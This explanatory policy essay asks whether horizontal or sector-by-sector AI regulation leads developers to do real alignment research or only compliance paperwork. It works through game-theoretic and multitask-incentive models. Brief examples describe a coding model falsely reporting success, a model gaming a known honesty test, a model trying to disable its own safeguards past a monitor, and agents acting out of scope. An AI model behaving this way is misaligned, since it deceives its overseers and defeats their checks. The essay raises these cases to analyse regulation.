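# Horizontal and sector-by-sector AI regulation: which leads developers to do alignment research and which to produce paperwork

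## The two regulatory designs and the two ways a developer can respond

Governments regulate artificial intelligence in two main ways. Horizontal regulation is one law that applies to AI across all industries. Sectoral regulation lets the regulator of each industry, such as medicine or finance, make and enforce its own rules for AI. Regulators under both designs now have to deal with general-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other businesses build into their products. The company that trains such a model is its developer.

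A developer facing a new rule can do research on its model or produce documents about it, and most will do some of each. The two regulatory designs may shift that mix in different directions, which matters because nobody yet has reliable methods for making these models act as intended.

The European Union's AI Act, the best-known horizontal law, sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices at the top level, including social scoring and apps that generate fake nude images of real people. The next level, high-risk uses, includes software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan, so the same law covers schools, employers and banks.

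Britain's rules for tools that listen to medical consultations and write them up are an example of sectoral regulation. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including software. Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a tool that only transcribes or summarises the conversation is not a device, but one that also suggests diagnoses is, and its manufacturer must comply with the device regulations. If the device is above the lowest risk class, an approved body (an outside organisation that assesses devices) must certify it.

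Whether software counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer claims for it. The MHRA gives the example of two note-taking tools with identical functions, one of which is a medical device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Both tools could use the same general-purpose model.

### From developer to user

At least one other company usually comes between an AI developer and the person its system affects. This downstream firm adapts the model or builds a product on it, then sells the result to a hospital, an employer or a member of the public.

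The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a 2024 response to a public consultation, describes one such chain with invented companies. An accountancy firm buys an off-the-shelf recruitment tool from a British software company, which built it using a powerful model from a developer abroad. Biased employment records were used in the training. The tool rejects a clearly suitable candidate, who brings a discrimination claim. The law commonly holds the last firm in the chain liable, here the accountants, and in limited circumstances it may also hold the software company liable. The developer is a step further away, and equality law in particular is hard to apply to anyone except the firm that deployed the tool.

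Medical regulation follows the same pattern. The MHRA wrote in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A firm that adapts the model for medical use probably is making a device, and must then provide clinical evidence and proof of orderly development for a component that somebody else built. The MHRA warned that the necessary documentation may not exist or may not be available to the firm, but said that this difficulty does not exempt the firm from the requirements.

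The downstream firm also has limited control over what it must answer for. The AI Airlock is the MHRA's trial programme for AI medical devices. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, which came out of a workshop in the programme on products that use language models, observes that the manufacturer's intent does not always determine the model's output. The MHRA's later *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* notes that the model alone can significantly shift a device's behaviour. A downstream firm can add filters, narrow the tasks it allows, test more or change supplier, but it generally can't retrain the model.

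A sector regulator usually deals with the downstream firm rather than the developer, partly because its powers apply to particular uses of AI, such as a diagnosis, a loan or a hiring decision. The developer of a general-purpose model has no particular use in mind, and the UK government concedes that such models do not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit. Another reason is that many leading developers are foreign. Developers can also use contracts to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, and the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large technology companies have far too much freedom to do so.

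Some regulators, however, can already enforce existing law against developers. In finance, the UK government has the power to bring critical outside suppliers, which could include AI companies, under direct oversight. According to MLex's *UK govt, regulators 'not doing enough' on AI risks in finance* (2026), a parliamentary committee complained in January that the government had not yet used this power.

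### Alignment work and compliance paperwork

Alignment work is research and engineering to make a model act as intended, and to check that it does. Compliance paperwork is records, reports and sign-offs meant to show that a firm followed a rule.

In practice, alignment research and paperwork overlap a good deal. The MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose* tells device makers to design, test and monitor their products to the state of the art, and counts the documents that support the safety claim as part of that duty. Researchers also keep records, because an experiment without them is hard to repeat or challenge. The existence of a document therefore doesn't show which of the two a developer is doing. A better test is whether the activity would change how the model behaves, or what is known about it, even if no official ever read the document.

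Take a dangerous-capability test. Staff give a model tasks that would be alarming if it could do them, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a company's network, and measure how far it gets. Suppose they start months before release, with the model's safeguards switched off, and try hard to draw the ability out. They will learn something about the model whether or not anyone outside sees the result. Now suppose they rerun last year's questions a week before a launch whose date is already fixed, and everyone in the building could have guessed the score. That version produces a table for the file. (Strictly, a capability test measures what a model can do, not what it tends to do. It belongs with alignment work because a developer needs the answer to decide how much checking and containment the model requires.)

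Writing a safety justification, a document that argues why the risk from a model is acceptable, can generate research even though the document looks like paperwork. Suppose the argument depends on the claim that the developer's monitoring software would catch a model trying to disable its own safeguards. Someone looks for evidence, finds none, and runs the experiment. The monitor misses a third of the attempts, so the engineers rebuild it. All of this would have happened without any official being involved. But if a compliance team assembles the same document from existing results after the company has decided to release the model, neither the model nor anyone's knowledge of it changes.

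Training a model to deceive less seems the alignment work least likely to turn into paperwork, but even it can if a regulator accepts the score on one known honesty test as proof. Say a coding model sometimes reports that its program works when it doesn't. Researchers give it tasks it cannot complete, reward it for admitting failure, and then count its false reports on new tasks. If the count falls, they have changed the model without needing a document. But a developer that only has to pass the known test can train on questions much like those in it until the score looks good, while the model goes on misreporting in ordinary use.

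The counterfactual removes the reader but leaves the rule in place, so a developer that rebuilds its monitor only because a law forced it to write the justification has still done alignment work, and the law deserves the credit. A document that fails the test can still be useful, because it can give an official grounds to stop a release or give an outside expert something to check. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), another UK parliamentary report, lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the country's arrangements, and a verifier would need written claims to work from. But such paperwork is useful only when a competent person reads it and can act on it.

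The test is also hard for outsiders to apply. They mostly see a company's documents, and a justification can read much the same whether or not it led to an experiment.

### The earlier debate over horizontal and vertical rules

Policy analysts were debating the two designs before developers' safety research figured much in the debate. In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, compared the EU's draft AI Act with China's rules on recommendation algorithms and AI-generated media. It called the Chinese approach "vertical", meaning separate regulations for particular applications or types of AI. This is close to sectoral regulation but does not require a separate regulator for each industry.

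Carnegie found that neither the EU's system nor China's is purely horizontal or vertical. The EU wrote broad requirements into one law and left technical standards bodies to make them precise. China wrote narrow rules but built a common registry, where companies file information about their algorithms, and reused it across regulations. On Carnegie's account, a horizontal law gives businesses predictability and covers gaps that overstretched sector regulators would leave. But it becomes outdated unless legislators keep amending it, and weak if industry dominates the bodies that write the standards. Vertical rules can closely fit a specific harm, but they risk creating a costly patchwork in which each agency invents its own tools. Carnegie concluded that governments need elements of both.

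A year later, the legal scholar Asress Adimi Gikay (2024) sided with the UK in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism*, arguing that the EU's list of high-risk uses is too rigid to regulate in proportion to risk. For example, a delivery robot with a seat and three wheels falls under EU rules for light vehicles, while one without a seat may fall under the machinery rules. If the rules that apply require an outside safety assessment, the robot's AI counts as high-risk, whether the robot runs in a closed warehouse or on a crowded street. Gikay also cited a study of about 100 business AI systems in which the high-risk status of 40% was unclear. The Commission can add uses to the list, but only under eight existing headings, and the European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six with an extension.

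The EU has since amended the AI Act. According to the Council of the EU's June 2026 press release *Artificial Intelligence*, the amending law exempts machinery from the Act's direct application and lets the Commission put AI requirements into the machinery rules instead. For medical devices, toys and lifts, a new procedure can limit the Act's application where the sector's own law already contains similar requirements. Gikay's seatless robot would be regulated differently today.

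Gikay's case leaves out the developer. Gikay deliberately leaves the EU's rules on general-purpose models for separate treatment, but does criticize the EU for neglecting the AI supply chain, in which larger companies can use contracts to avoid accountability. That criticism is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to the UK's approach, where the Joint Committee on Human Rights found the same problem two years later.

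UK regulators and the UK government have drawn different conclusions from the fact that these models are general-purpose. According to Computer Weekly, the regulators told a parliamentary committee that this is exactly why sector regulators, who know their own domains, should handle AI, with a coordinating body to help them. The government prefers to regulate uses, but in 2024 it had already drawn nearly the opposite conclusion about the most capable models. A single flaw in one model could cause harm in healthcare and recruitment at once, and the organisations using the model may be badly placed to find or fix it. Both points can be true. A hospital regulator knows best how much harm a bad diagnosis does, but that knowledge doesn't help it find out why a model misleads its users.

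Carnegie and Gikay judge the designs by cost, predictability, coverage and adaptability, which are reasonable criteria for a legislator. Neither asks which rules would lead a developer to do more safety research, and a design could do well on all four criteria without changing developers' research.

### Four choices that the label leaves open

In *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed avoiding arguments over regulatory labels by looking at the four parts of every regulation: a regulator, a target, a command and consequences. For AI, this means choosing who checks compliance, whom the rule binds, what it requires of them and what happens if they don't comply.

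The target can be the developer, the downstream firm or both. The command can prescribe a specific action, such as installing ventilation, or it can require disclosure. A performance standard sets the result and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule requires a firm to plan for and manage a risk but lets it choose how. Coglianese points out that a command merely to plan gives firms the most flexibility. A developer could use that flexibility to start a new line of research or to produce a well-written plan.

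The body that writes a rule usually enforces it too, but not always. That body may be an industry association or even the firm itself. Consequences can be penalties for breaking the rule or rewards for following it, such as permission to sell a product. They can also be flat or graduated. A flat fine is the same for a trivial breach and a serious one, while an emissions tax rises with every unit of pollution.

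Whether regulation is horizontal or sectoral determines very little about whom it binds or what it requires. A horizontal law could bind only the businesses that use AI and require only an annual form from them. Under a sectoral design, a financial regulator with the right powers could order a developer to demonstrate that its model does not mislead customers, and bar banks from using the model until the developer has done so.

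The EU's law is horizontal and has two layers. The first binds developers of general-purpose models and requires those with the most capable models to keep up with the state of the art in safety. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces this layer. The second binds companies according to how they use AI. Under the 2026 amendments, its high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. When a developer builds a product on its own model, the AI Office also supervises that product, with exceptions for areas such as policing, border control and finance.

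The UK relies on its sector regulators and has no statute for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers cooperate with government testers voluntarily. Between them, US states use both designs. California has legislated for the developers of frontier models, while Illinois has legislated for a single use of AI, hiring.

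## Whether the law binds the model's developer or the business that uses it

Sectoral rules mostly bind the business that uses the model, while the EU's law binds the developer too. How much this matters for alignment work depends on how the two firms respond to each other. A company that sells software to hospitals and has to meet a safety standard might insist on a safer model, and the developer would then do more research. Or the developer might leave the safety work to that company, which has to meet the standard anyway.

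Researchers have studied this with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best move depends on what the others do. Two recent papers disagree about whether regulating the business that uses the model can make the finished product less safe.

### A game between a developer and one customer

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a game with a regulator, a developer and a downstream firm. It has four steps:

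1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the downstream firm or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue from the finished product.
3. The developer builds the model and brings it to a safety level, x.
4. The downstream firm adapts the model and brings the product to its final safety level, y, which cannot be lower than x.

Either firm can walk away, and then both get nothing. In the simplest version safety is the only thing the firms invest in, and their payoffs are:

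Developer: s·r·y − c₀·x²

Downstream firm: (1 − s)·r·y − c₁·(y − x)²

Here s is the developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm. Customers pay more for a safer product even without a law. Because the costs are quadratic, each further step in safety costs more than the one before.

Solving the game starts with the downstream firm, which moves last. If c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally, each unit of safety the downstream firm adds earns it 0.5. Adding an amount z costs z², so the marginal cost is 2z, and the firm stops when 2z reaches 0.5, at z = 0.25. It adds this amount whatever the developer has done, so each unit of safety the developer adds raises final safety by a full unit. By the same arithmetic, the developer also stops at 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each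 firm's payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25², or 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.4 for the downstream firm alone, below the 0.5 the product reached without a law. If the developer invests nothing, the downstream firm must still bring the product up to 0.4. The firm will do so because its payoff of 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.4² = 0.04 is better than walking away with nothing. The developer then collects 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned without the law. So it stops investing, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, an effect Laufer and colleagues call backfiring.

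A floor of 0.6 on the downstream firm does raise final safety to 0.6. The firm would lose money if it did all the work itself (0.3 − 0.36 = −0.06), so the developer has to contribute enough to keep it from quitting. The smallest contribution that does this is 0.6 − √0.3, or about 0.052, roughly a fifth of the 0.25 the developer invested with no law. The floor has to reach about 0.93 before the developer invests 0.25 again.

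| Floor on developer | Floor on downstream firm | Developer invests | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Downstream firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.6 | 0.052 | 0.6 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first and last rows are Laufer and colleagues' own results. The other three apply their formulas with the revenue share fixed at one half.

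With an equal split, floors below 0.375 change nothing, because coasting would earn the developer less than 0.1875. Floors between 0.375 and 0.5 lower safety. A cautious regulator might well set a floor in this range, slightly below what the industry already achieves, to avoid burdening anyone. The range is narrower when the developer's share is small, running only from 0.45 to 0.5 if it gets a fifth of the revenue. But Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed split in which both firms get something, at least one floor below the unregulated level lowers safety.

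The size of the effect depends heavily on whether the revenue split stays fixed when the law changes. In the paper's example of backfiring, the floor is 0.49 and the firms, knowing this, choose the split that maximises their combined payoff. The developer gets 351/400 of the revenue, about 88%, and invests 0.245 instead of 0.25. Final safety falls only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49. If the firms bargain in the same way under the floor of 0.4, the formulas give no backfiring. The firms would set the developer's share just under 0.4, where it earns slightly more by investing than by not investing. It would invest about 0.2, and final safety would stay at 0.5. Under the floor of 0.6, the developer would invest 0.3, more than with no law, but the downstream firm would have a payoff of zero and might not agree to the split. The developer therefore withdraws completely, as in the table, only if the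 firms can't or don't adjust their contract when the law changes.

Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 cases of a fuller game, in which both firms invest in performance as well as safety. They varied the floors and the revenue split, and again found that a floor backfired when it was just below the unregulated level and applied mostly to the downstream firm. They then varied how much work on safety raises or lowers the cost of work on performance. When the law bound only the downstream firm, the developer put its effort into performance and left safety to the downstream firm. In another example, with one developer and downstream firms in three domains, a floor on the downstream firms made products in two of the domains less safe.

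All the downstream firms in that example face the same floor, whereas sectoral regulation usually applies to one industry at a time. If a health regulator's rule gives a developer less reason to make its model safer for hospitals, the developer still earns more from banks and law firms by making it safer. A weak rule in one industry would therefore probably do less damage than the two-firm game implies, and a strong rule would do less good.

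### Why both firms can gain from stricter rules

In the last row of the table, the law forces both firms to spend more on safety than they chose to, yet both are better off. Each firm's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25, and final safety doubles.

Without a law, each firm pays the whole cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue that work brings in, so both do too little. A promise to invest 0.5 each would fail because the downstream firm invests last. Once the developer has invested its 0.5, the downstream firm does best by adding only 0.25, which earns it 0.3125 instead of the 0.25 it would earn by keeping the promise. The developer is left with 0.125, less than if it had never made the deal. The developer can foresee this, so it doesn't invest the 0.5.

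Legal floors make the promise believable, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device. They prove that for any fixed split that gives both firms some revenue, some pair of floors slightly above the unregulated levels leaves both firms better off. In the worked case, floors of 0.5 and 1 are also the levels a single company would choose if it owned both firms.

The authors suggest that this may help explain why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation. The table also suggests a less flattering reason, which is that a developer could sincerely support AI regulation but want it to apply to somebody else. The developer does better under a floor of 0.6 on its customer alone (0.297) than under floors on both firms (0.25), and it does worst under a floor of 0.5 on itself alone (0.125).

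For alignment work, the important floor is the one on the developer. A floor of 0.5 on the developer alone doubles its investment and raises final safety to 0.75. Even a floor of 0.25, which is only what the developer invested voluntarily, can help when combined with the floor of 0.4 on the downstream firm. The developer can no longer cut its investment to zero, so the downstream floor stops backfiring and final safety returns to 0.5.

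### A game with competing customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) finds no backfiring. Its game has one developer and several competing downstream firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers each agency's costs, but it occasionally gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which hurts the agency's reputation. The developer pays nothing directly for these accidents.

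The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains separately with the developer over a fee for using the model. The firms then decide how much safety training to add themselves, and finally compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Tsoy takes the cost of accidents from scaling laws, the regular relationships that researchers have found between the amount of training data and a model's error rate. A firm's cost per unit sold is:

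a + b / N^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive the errors are, N is the effective number of safety training examples, and β sets how quickly more examples help. The first thousand examples prevent far more accidents than the tenth thousand. The firm's own k examples count in full, but the developer's n examples count only as n^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, because they fit the firm's task less well, so N = k + n^ρ.

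Each firm adds examples until the next one would cost more than the accidents it prevents, which gives it a target for N. Suppose the target is 100 and ρ is one half, so the developer's examples count as the square root of their number. If the developer collects 2,500 examples, it supplies the equivalent of 50, and each firm adds 50 of its own. If the developer collects 6,400, it supplies the equivalent of 80, and each firm adds only 20, so the total is still 100.

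Requiring the downstream firms to reach a final safety level of 90 changes nothing, because they already reach 100. A minimum of 130 raises safety by making each firm add 80 examples instead of 50. The developer doesn't cut back in either case. A minimum for the developer can't lower final safety, but a moderate one may not raise it. If the law required 6,400 examples from the developer, the firms would do less and final safety would stay at 100. Only a requirement above 10,000 examples would raise final safety.

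### What makes the difference

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simplified quadratic costs and to the fact that they don't directly model competition or bargaining between the firms. How the developer gets paid seems to matter most. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the firms fix the revenue split before the developer invests, so the customer keeps any money the developer's work saves it. Once a floor guarantees the final safety level, the developer earns nothing from extra work below that level, except by keeping the customer from quitting. In Tsoy's game, the firms negotiate the fee after the developer has invested, so the customer will pay more for a model that needs less further safety training. The developer can therefore still earn money from safety work under a floor, because that work saves the customer the cost of meeting the floor.

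This change is enough on its own, as a variant of the worked example shows. Costs are still quadratic, but the downstream firm keeps the revenue and pays the developer a lump-sum fee. The two agree on the fee after the developer has invested, and it gives the developer half the gain. With no law, the developer invests 0.25 and final safety is 0.75. A safety floor of 0.7 on the downstream firm changes nothing, but a floor of 0.9 raises the developer's investment to 0.3.

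Neither payment rule fits every real contract. A large bank may negotiate its own terms after testing a model, which is close to Tsoy's game. A small firm that pays a published price per token (the unit of text developers usually charge for) doesn't bargain. The developer profits from sparing that firm safety problems only if safety attracts customers or supports a higher list price.

In Tsoy's game, a downstream rule that doesn't backfire may still draw no extra safety work from the developer. In the travel agency example, raising the downstream minimum to 130 left the developer at 2,500 examples, and the agencies did all the extra work. This happens whenever the downstream firms were already doing some safety training, because each of the developer's examples saves them the same amount of money whatever the minimum is. A downstream rule can draw more from the developer only if the developer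 was doing all the safety training before. So on the assumptions of either game, a country that regulates only the businesses that use AI may get safer products without getting much more safety research from developers. That is a loss if the flaw lies in the model itself, where the downstream firm can't fix it.

### Why the developer may still do too little

Even when the fee reflects safety, the developer gets only part of the benefit, because it has already spent the money when bargaining begins and each customer keeps some of the gain. Tsoy's formulas imply that, under a flat subscription fee, a developer with half the bargaining power collects only a quarter as many training examples as would maximise the industry's total profit. This assumes that the effect of the examples grows with the square root of their number and that customers also do training. Fees per token weaken the incentive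 further, because they raise the cost of each sale and so reduce how much customers use the model.

The customers would gain as a group by paying the developer to do more safety work, but each negotiates alone, so none offers to. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem and suggests that the government could subsidise the work and recover part of the cost by taxing the industry. A moderate minimum for the developer also raises the industry's profit in this game, as long as the customers still do some training of their own.

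Competition pushes downstream firms, by contrast, to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because having fewer accidents lowers a firm's costs and gives it an advantage over rivals. Stronger competition doesn't always increase safety, though, because it also reduces the profits that make safety investment worthwhile.

Strict rules reduce profits in both games, and if they are strict enough, they can keep the product off the market. In Tsoy's, customers may decide that the model isn't worth the cost of making it compliant, and the developer may leave the market. In Laufer and colleagues' worked case with an equal split, neither firm will build the product if the floor on the downstream firm is above 2, four times the unregulated level. Keeping a product off the market may be the right outcome if nobody can make it safe enough, but the developer may still not do the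 missing research, particularly if it can sell the same model in a country with weaker rules.

Legal liability for accidents seems a more direct way to reach the developer. Tsoy finds that if the law only moves some existing liability from the downstream firms to the developer, nobody's safety investment changes. The developer charges higher fees to cover its new costs, and everyone's profits stay the same. Adding new liability raises investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the added liability mainly makes the product less profitable, and investment falls.

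That seems to conflict with a principle from the economics of accident law, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI supply chains: if several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them with no exposure encourages that party to do too little. Tsoy's firms avoid this problem because they know the risks and can negotiate the fee and the amount of safety training together. Real customers often know much less. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users understand best how they will use a system, but may be unaware of failures that someone further up the chain has already identified. A customer won't pay to fix a flaw it hasn't heard of, so it matters a great deal which firm the law holds liable.

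### What customers will pay for

The developer invests in safety in both games even without a law, because safety is worth money to somebody downstream. There is some evidence that businesses care. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey with that result; agents are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Firms also seem to be getting more careful about what they let agents do. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports VentureBeat's surveys of organisations that use agents. In July, 75% said they let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, with no human review, or were preparing to within a year. In August, 56% did. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who answered. Still, a customer that has a person approve each change gets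 less out of the agent, so a developer that could regain the customer's trust would have more to sell.

However, a dissatisfied customer can't leave quickly. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those surveyed, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system in the past year. Of these, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of additional engineering, and only 13% said it took almost no effort.

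Tsoy's appendix on markets with several developers assumes that switching developers is hard, because otherwise they would undercut each other until none made any profit from serving customers. Under this assumption, developers invest as much in safety as a single developer would and charge lower fees. But the difficulty of switching also weakens the customer's threat to leave after a safety failure, and the appendix doesn't deal with customers who discover the failure only after they have built their product.

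Consumers will also pay for some protections, at least for privacy. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), respondents chose between hypothetical AI assistant subscriptions with different prices and privacy terms. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak, and the average bid was close to the guarantee's value under economic theory.

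Both experiments offered people a feature they could understand and a promise they could rely on. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* cautions that a perfect guarantee may be a stronger signal than most real labels can give. Alignment is harder to sell because no developer can guarantee that its model will never deceive a user, and a buyer comparing two models has little way to tell which developer did the better research. Some consumer preferences may even hinder alignment research. A developer's staff can learn how a model misbehaves in ordinary use by reading conversations, but that is the feature people in one of the experiments would pay most to avoid.

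### Risks outside both games

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk and considers only lower-impact errors that follow scaling laws. Laufer and colleagues' game also leaves out rare disasters, since it assumes that revenue rises in step with safety. This is a serious gap for general-purpose models. A travel agency loses customers when its chatbot gives bad advice, so it has a reason to pay for a better one. If a model helped someone carry out a devastating attack, most of the victims would have no contract with the developer or any downstream firm, and the damage could exceed what either company could pay. Ordinary customers have little reason to pay for research against such a risk, and bargaining over fees won't give them one.

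Research on these risks also helps companies that didn't pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes AI safety research as having large spillovers and high upfront costs, which lead companies to invest too little in it, especially when they are racing for market share. If one developer discovers how to detect deception and publishes the method, its rivals can use it for free. Laufer and colleagues' game has only one developer. Tsoy extends it to several, but each one's safety work benefits only its own customers. Both games therefore leave out spillovers between developers, which are probably a stronger reason for underinvestment in basic alignment research than in the extra training examples in Tsoy's game.

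Both also assume that a regulator can measure safety. Laufer and colleagues put everything from toxic language to manipulation on a single scale. Tsoy's appendix allows several safety properties at once, but each needs its own scaling law, and spending on one never makes another harder or more expensive to achieve. These assumptions might hold for how often a chatbot gives legal advice, but they don't hold for whether a model would behave differently if it knew nobody was watching, because researchers have no agreed unit for that and no curve showing how much more training would help.

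Finally, every firm that stays in either game actually meets its floor. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, and Laufer and colleagues rule out any investment below the minimum, so neither firm can satisfy the regulator with a convincing document instead. Allowing that would change the calculation for both. If a firm can meet a floor of 0.6 on paper for less than the safety work would cost, it has no reason to do the work or to ask its supplier for a safer model.

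## Why duties that can be checked may draw effort away from research that cannot

A developer can satisfy a rule with a convincing document only if the regulator can't tell the document from real safety work. How hard it is to tell depends partly on the kind of rule. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether they target the planning, action or results stage of a firm's work. The regulator has to observe something different at each stage, and in alignment research some of it is very hard to observe.

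### What a regulator must be able to observe

The simplest kind of rule prescribes a method. An inspector only has to check that the firm used it, but the regulator must know beforehand that the method works. Coglianese and Lazer argue that regulators can realistically know this when firms operate in similar ways and their technology is stable, and neither is true of AI. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a rule that bans developers from using race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate from data that track race, such as postcodes, and the ban could even stop the developer from detecting the discrimination.

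A regulator can set a performance standard without knowing how to make a product safe, but it must be able to measure safety, or something that closely tracks it, at a reasonable cost. Coglianese and Crum think this can work for narrow uses of AI. A car's braking system, for instance, should pass the usual braking test whether or not it contains AI. But general-purpose models have too many uses for one test, and their harmful outputs may be too numerous or too hard to define for an outsider to monitor. Sector regulators have an advantage because they deal with narrow uses and often have tests already. Still, testing one product shows little about how the underlying model would behave in other uses.

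Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for a management-based rule when the regulator can neither measure the result nor name the right method. Coglianese and Crum recommend this kind of rule for AI. A developer would have to document what its system is for, list the ways it could fail, test it with attacks, fix the problems it finds and repeat the cycle. They compare the rule to a dog's leash, which leaves room to explore but needs someone to hold it. The regulator must be able to tell a serious plan from a perfunctory one and check that the firm carried it out. Otherwise, Coglianese and Crum warn, firms may just "go through the motions".

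Coglianese and Lazer classify disclosure duties by their purpose. Disclosure is the goal itself when a duty is meant to inform the public. A duty meant to make managers pay attention to the harm their firm does is an elementary management-based rule, since planning starts with gathering information. In both cases, someone must be able to check that the disclosure is true and complete, because otherwise the most candid firm will look the most dangerous.

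Liability requires less of the regulator in advance, but a court must later recognise the harm and trace it to the firm. Coglianese and Lazer note that liability alone is sometimes too weak, especially for pollution. They also point out that food contamination is hard to trace to one processing plant, so each plant has too little reason to prevent it. Someone harmed by an AI product may have similar trouble showing whether the fault lay in the model or in what a downstream firm did with it.

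Management-based rules therefore seem to be the best fit for general-purpose models. But they produce records that officials can easily count, while the research those records describe is much harder to assess.

### Rewarding one of two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why rewarding the easily measured part of a job can damage the rest. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989, one teacher in South Carolina gave students the test answers to improve her own performance rating.

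A regulated developer is in a similar position to the teacher. Suppose it puts effort t₁ into records and t₂ into alignment research, at a cost of:

½(t₁² + t₂²) + k·t₁·t₂

It earns p₁ for each unit of records, mostly by avoiding penalties, and p₂ for each unit of research. If the regulator can't observe research, p₂ has to come from elsewhere, such as customers, the company's reputation or its staff's own concern about the risks. The number k describes how the two tasks affect each other. If k is positive, they compete: work on records makes research more expensive, perhaps because the same few people do both. If k is negative, they support each other, as when a well-kept log of experiments saves a researcher from repeating one. (Holmstrom and Milgrom's own model is more general and includes risk and errors in measurement.)

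The developer adds effort to each task until the next unit would cost as much as it earns. This gives two equations:

t₁ + k·t₂ = p₁

t₂ + k·t₁ = p₂

Solving them for research gives:

t₂ = (p₂ − k·p₁) / (1 − k²)

The table keeps p₂ at 1 and doubles the reward for records.

| How the tasks interact | Reward for records, p₁ | Records, t₁ | Research, t₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete (k = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
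| Compete (k = 0.5) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Independent (k = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Independent (k = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Support each other (k = −0.5) | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Support each other (k = −0.5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The stricter duty cuts research by a third, from 1 to 0.67, when the tasks compete, but raises it from about 1.67 to 2 when they support each other. The official sees more records in both cases and could easily conclude that the rule is working. So for each legal duty, one has to ask whether it makes research easier or harder for the developer.

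Whether the tasks compete or support each other matters most for research that customers won't pay for, such as work on catastrophic risks, where p₂ is probably low. If the tasks compete and p₂ is 0.5, raising p₁ from 0.5 to 1 cuts research from 0.33 units to zero. But if the tasks support each other, a developer with p₁ at 1 will do 0.67 units of research even when p₂ is zero, because the research makes the required records easier to produce.

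Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly study tasks that compete for a worker's attention. For such tasks, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the argument for rewarding the other. Sometimes the best contract is a flat wage with no bonus. If record-keeping takes researchers away from their work, a regulator who applied this to AI would penalize missing records only lightly.

They also point out that an employer can encourage a task by making the alternatives less attractive. In their model, a firm should restrict its workers' outside activities most tightly when it can't easily measure the work it wants from them. Launch work also competes with alignment research, and at a company about to release a product it may draw away more effort than record-keeping does. A law could, for instance, require a minimum interval between the end of training and release. Officials could enforce this by checking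 the dates, and the company would gain less by moving its researchers to launch work, though the law couldn't ensure that the interval was used well.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Many companies do something like this when they set up a compliance department. At an AI developer, a separate department protects the researchers' time and moves k towards zero. But the developer also loses the benefit of a negative k, because compliance staff who find a gap in the evidence usually can't run the experiment that would fill it.

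### How far experts agree about safety research

A regulator could avoid this problem by rewarding alignment research directly, but only if someone could recognise good research. Papers, staff and computing time are fairly easy to count, but a developer can increase all three without learning much.

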